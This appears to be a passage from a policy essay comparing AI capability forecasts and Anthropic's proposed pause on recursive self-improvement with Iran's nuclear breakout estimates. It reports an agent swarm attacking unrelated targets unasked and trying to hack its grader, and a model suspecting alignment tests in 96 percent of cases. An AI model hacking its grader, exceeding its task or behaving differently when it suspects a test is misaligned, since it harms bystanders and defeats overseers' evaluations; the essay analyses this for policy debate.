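The measurements are harder to reproduce for AI. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium until 2025, but outsiders may not even know that a company's best model exists. METR's study shows that access can partly solve this problem, at least when the company is willing to grant it.

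Above all, AI has nothing like the significant quantity. The published figures measure different things:

| Source | What it estimates | End point |
|---|---|---|
| The LessWrong proposal | 1–2 years at the current pace | Full recursive self-improvement |
| AI Futures Project | Probably 2027 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers |
| AI Futures Project | 35–65 percent chance before 2028 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks |
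| METR | Progress about twice as fast as before | None |
| OpenAI | 46 percent of certain research tasks | None |

METR and OpenAI give something like a rate of progress, but estimating how soon dangerous AI could be built also requires knowing how far current systems are from it. Barnett's definition would make that distance short, because he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, or if someone could modify it to do so. He thinks existing systems don't meet this definition, but a reader who accepts METR's estimate of how much AI already contributes to research could reasonably disagree.

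Better access to AI companies can't show how capable a model has to be before it is dangerous, so governments would have to choose an end point for their estimates, as the IAEA's advisers did in 1977. Governments could use a score on a set of tests, although Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and are hard to translate into a level of risk. Even a disputed end point would let people compare estimates. When Kuperman and the Obama administration disagreed about Iran's breakout time, both sides could see how much of the gap came from the amount of material they assumed.

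A fixed end point would also let governments test part of an estimate. The United States reportedly tests its assumptions about Iran's IR-1s on centrifuges of the same basic design. A government could similarly give a team a fixed number of chips, the best open-weight model and a month, then measure how far the team gets towards a harmless stand-in for the dangerous capability.

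## Capability, intent and politics in AI estimates

Critics of breakout time say that people mistake a measure of capability for evidence of intent, and that politicians quote whichever figure helps them. Both criticisms apply to AI estimates, but the first needs some adjustment because an AI model can do harm that its developers did not intend.

### The developer's aims and the model's tendencies

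For Iran, intent meant the aims of its leaders. An AI developer also has aims, but its model, unlike uranium, may behave in ways the developer didn't choose. Researchers therefore distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do. Two models might be equally able to break into computer networks, but one does it only when asked, while the other sometimes does it during an unrelated task.

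Training compute gives no information about what a developer wants to do with a model or how the model tends to behave. A company designing medicines and a government planning to attack power grids could each train a model with 10^26 FLOP. Two developers could use the same compute and network design and get models that behave very differently, because they trained them on different examples and rewarded different results.

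Anthropic's chief executive relied on this distinction when he called for slower AI development in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the system grading their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

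Unlike most estimates of capability latency, this one includes an assumption about propensity, that the agents' behaviour wouldn't improve. If developers corrected that behaviour, the same abilities would be less dangerous. Amodei offers the figure of six to twelve months as a worry, so it deserves less weight than a measured rate of progress.

### Harm that nobody intends

Japan's plutonium can't become a bomb unless its government decides to make one, whereas the OpenAI incident required no such decision. Some people therefore think a developer's intentions matter less in AI than a government's do in the nuclear case.

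The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the point with a car driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver does not want to go over the edge, but that is little comfort at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalls comparing Amodei's September proposal to slowing to about 50, although the driver ought to stop.

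Amodei accepts that accidents are possible but thinks developers can make them very unlikely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he writes that the danger depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming.

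A developer's aims therefore still matter, mainly because they affect how much care it takes. The aims of a model's users matter too, because some may want to do harm. Here AI again differs from uranium. Outsiders could judge Japan's intentions by studying one government, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, they would have to judge everyone who downloads them.

The argument about accidents makes a stronger case for limiting capability in AI than the one critics rejected for Iran, but it doesn't make every capable model a threat. A model that behaved reliably well, in the hands of a careful company, would be in much the same position as Japan's plutonium, though it is hard to find out whether a model's behaviour is reliable.

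### Testing a model that suspects a test

Testers can place a model in a situation where it could misbehave and watch what it does, but the result is hard to interpret if the model recognises the situation as a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

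That figure makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. Tests of capability are less exposed to this problem, since a model that writes a working program in a test has shown that it can write one. In tests of propensity, bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, because it proves that the model will misbehave under at least some conditions.

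Intelligence agencies had a similar problem with Iran, whose officials knew that other governments were watching them. AI evaluators have an advantage over those agencies because they can run the same model thousands of times in different situations. In his September essay, Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers now want to study.

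### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up the company's research, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

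*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) mentions only that Anthropic had said it met its own threshold. Readers would probably assume that this claim rested on a measurement. Reports of Iran's breakout time similarly left out the conditions attached to the estimates.

A good reason to let an expectation trigger safeguards is that if a company waits for proof that AI is dramatically speeding up its research, the safeguards will arrive after the speed-up. The IAEA's conversion times are also deliberately pessimistic, but the agency applies them to material that inspectors can weigh, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can check what the company expects.

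Someone worried about AI would see the declaration as a warning, but an investor reading the filing could take it as a sign that the company's products were about to improve much faster.

### Amodei's plan and its trigger

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

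The most unusual proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After a company trained a much stronger model, it would have to wait before using that model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

Capability triggers this wait. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage, which applies the wait to a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" and gives no figure for training compute. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei had floated two methods for pacing in general in September. A government could limit the compute a company spends on capabilities research, or block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He now prefers the thresholds because they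 reward a company for making its models safer.

Compute might still help determine which companies the law covers. Parekh says Amodei wants to strengthen California's SB 53 and New York's similar law, both of which define frontier models by training compute.

A capability trigger tracks the danger more closely than a compute trigger but is harder to apply, because an agency would have to test the finished model and then decide whether it was "significantly" better than the last one. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. He supports letting the government block models, but thinks arguments over individual decisions would be unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

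### Sixty days compared with a year

The wait of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan gives other people time only while the company obeys it. The finished model is already on the company's servers, so a company willing to break the rule could start using it at once. The Iran deal, by contrast, secured the 12 months that American negotiators wanted by taking away uranium and centrifuges, so Iran would have needed about a year even if it had broken its promises.

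In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) write that Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. This is a better comparison than breakout time. A control rod regulates a process the operator wants to continue, and it doesn't protect anyone from an operator who pulls it out.

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long the wait would delay superintelligence. Lifland used his group's modelling to estimate the delay to two other milestones.

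| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
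| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| One training run delayed by 6 weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

The delays are modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the 60 to 90 day wait also generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Both sets of estimates come from one group's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

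In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, the wait he proposes would provide a few months. Lifland recommends a longer wait, which would provide more time.

The proposed 60 to 90 days is also short compared with the time institutions take to act. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA official, expected that confirming a disputed violation by Iran could take three months or more. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks (77 days) after Amodei's September essay, Washington had produced no new AI laws and no real enforcement.

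Two or three months might still be enough to test one model and decide what to do about it, if evaluators were already inside the company and an agency already had the power to act.

### What Anthropic did itself

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better prevent misuse. Constantin reports that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had moved earlier.

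In *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Reuters interpreted the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors, who want new models quickly. Amodei says the 14-day period may get longer. He defends the six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

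That may be true of the company's commercial position, but Lifland's modelling suggests that the postponement barely delays dangerous AI, since research continues during it. Häggström was harsher about the 14 days. He optimistically assumes six more generations of models before a critical level of capability, and even then the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. He decided that his earlier comparison had been too kind, and that Amodei was really offering to slow the car from 90 to 85.

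### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He had made a similar accusation in September. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of an Anthropic researcher that set off the new demands for reform.

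Sacks's main argument is about cost. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, especially if they sell a single family of models. He thinks the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic also has a financial motive for wanting regulation, because it can't afford to lose its share of an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

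The objection about cost is reasonable, but it is weaker against duties that apply only to frontier models. Legislators could also exempt small developers, as California and New York partly do. But exemptions leave some risks unaddressed, such as those from small models that anyone can download and modify.

Other parts of the plan don't fit the accusation well. A company seeking protection would normally want one lenient federal law that overrode state laws and limited its liability. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he says complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Someone can accept this and still not want AI companies to write the law, as Noah (2026) does in the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*.

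In September Sacks had also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, their call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic has since taken some measures, and OpenAI has disclosed that it paused training its most capable models in September. Neither has slowed down as much as its leaders say the industry should.

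### The charge of racing

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the complaint that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its February decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

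Sacks suspects Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, while the statement accuses it of contributing to the danger. The statement's signatories included safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so a signature doesn't show that someone shares Amodei's fears.

Anthropic's own documents give the critics some support. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's October filing to go public, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. In his reading, the filing warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and that most forms of pacing must apply to the whole industry. Amodei's November essay says it would be dangerous for any company to pursue full recursive self-improvement. The two documents are compatible only if Anthropic can stop short of full recursive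 self-improvement, and nobody has yet specified where it would stop.

### Agreement among the laboratory heads

Within nine hours of Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct. Their agreement was notable because they compete fiercely and Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Berkowitz suggested that self-interest may also have played a part, since endorsing restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

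By 30 November it was clearer that they supported different things. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which companies would raise only after proving their safeguards. Parekh points out that the two men specified no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Their agreement is good evidence that the heads of the leading laboratories take the danger seriously, or at least want to appear to, but much weaker evidence for Amodei's particular plan.

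### One estimate for several purposes

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before can support several incompatible conclusions.

Advocates of restraint can argue that safety work will fall behind unless development slows. Lifland would go much further than Amodei and pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

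People who favor racing can use the same number to make their case. If AI speeds up AI research, whoever is ahead may pull further ahead, and a country that pauses could lose its lead for good. On the day of the September essay, Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, and he considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

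For an investor, the same finding is good news about Anthropic's future products. Scripps News ran the AP report under a headline that mentioned both the company's rapid acceleration and the calls for a slowdown, which also made the estimate look like evidence of hypocrisy.

These people may all be using the estimate correctly. METR measured a rate of progress. Whether a faster rate calls for caution or haste depends on how dangerous the resulting AI would be and what China would do, which METR did not measure. Iran's breakout time could likewise be used to argue for a deal or an attack, depending on what people believed about Iran's leaders.

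### Who holds the evidence

Until June 2025, supporters and opponents of the Iran nuclear deal could argue from the same IAEA figures for Iran's declared uranium, and the agency had no product to sell. AI developers, by contrast, hold most of the evidence about themselves, including how much compute they use, how their unreleased models behave and how much those models help with research.

A company may overstate its progress to impress investors or understate it to keep regulators away. METR could tell that Anthropic's August report had understated the company's acceleration only because Anthropic had given METR's researchers access. Anthropic then decided how much of their evidence the public could see.

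Outsiders learn some things about internal models from employees. VandeHei and Allen report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Amodei has confirmed some of this reporting. But outsiders can't test models that only employees can use, and employees' opinions, however well informed, can't replace measurements.

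Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluator, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, describes outside teams with desks, badges and company laptops, free to publish what they find. Such a team might see more of a company's daily work than nuclear inspectors see of a state's. But its position is less secure, because Anthropic invited its evaluators and could ask them to leave, whereas IAEA inspectors have a treaty right to enter. The law Amodei proposes would give evaluators a similar right. A treaty doesn't guarantee access, as Iran has shown, but it makes a refusal visible and gives other governments grounds to object.

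### Where the comparison is weak

American and Israeli officials were estimating the capabilities of an adversary that denied wanting a bomb. AI companies, by contrast, are describing their own capabilities, and they say openly that they are trying to build more powerful systems. Outsiders therefore have less to guess about a developer's general aim and more to guess about its caution and whether it would stop if its own test results showed that it should.

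The warnings also come from the people creating the danger. Iranian officials sometimes hinted at their country's nuclear capability to deter an attack, but they didn't ask other governments to restrain them. Amodei and Altman do ask for limits. Those limits could cost them money, which makes their warnings more credible, but might cost their competitors more, which makes the warnings less credible.

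The political stakes have differed too. American and Israeli leaders used claims about how close Iran was to a bomb to justify going to war. In the disputes of autumn 2026, people used AI estimates to argue about legislation, competition with China and the conduct of a company that was selling shares to the public.
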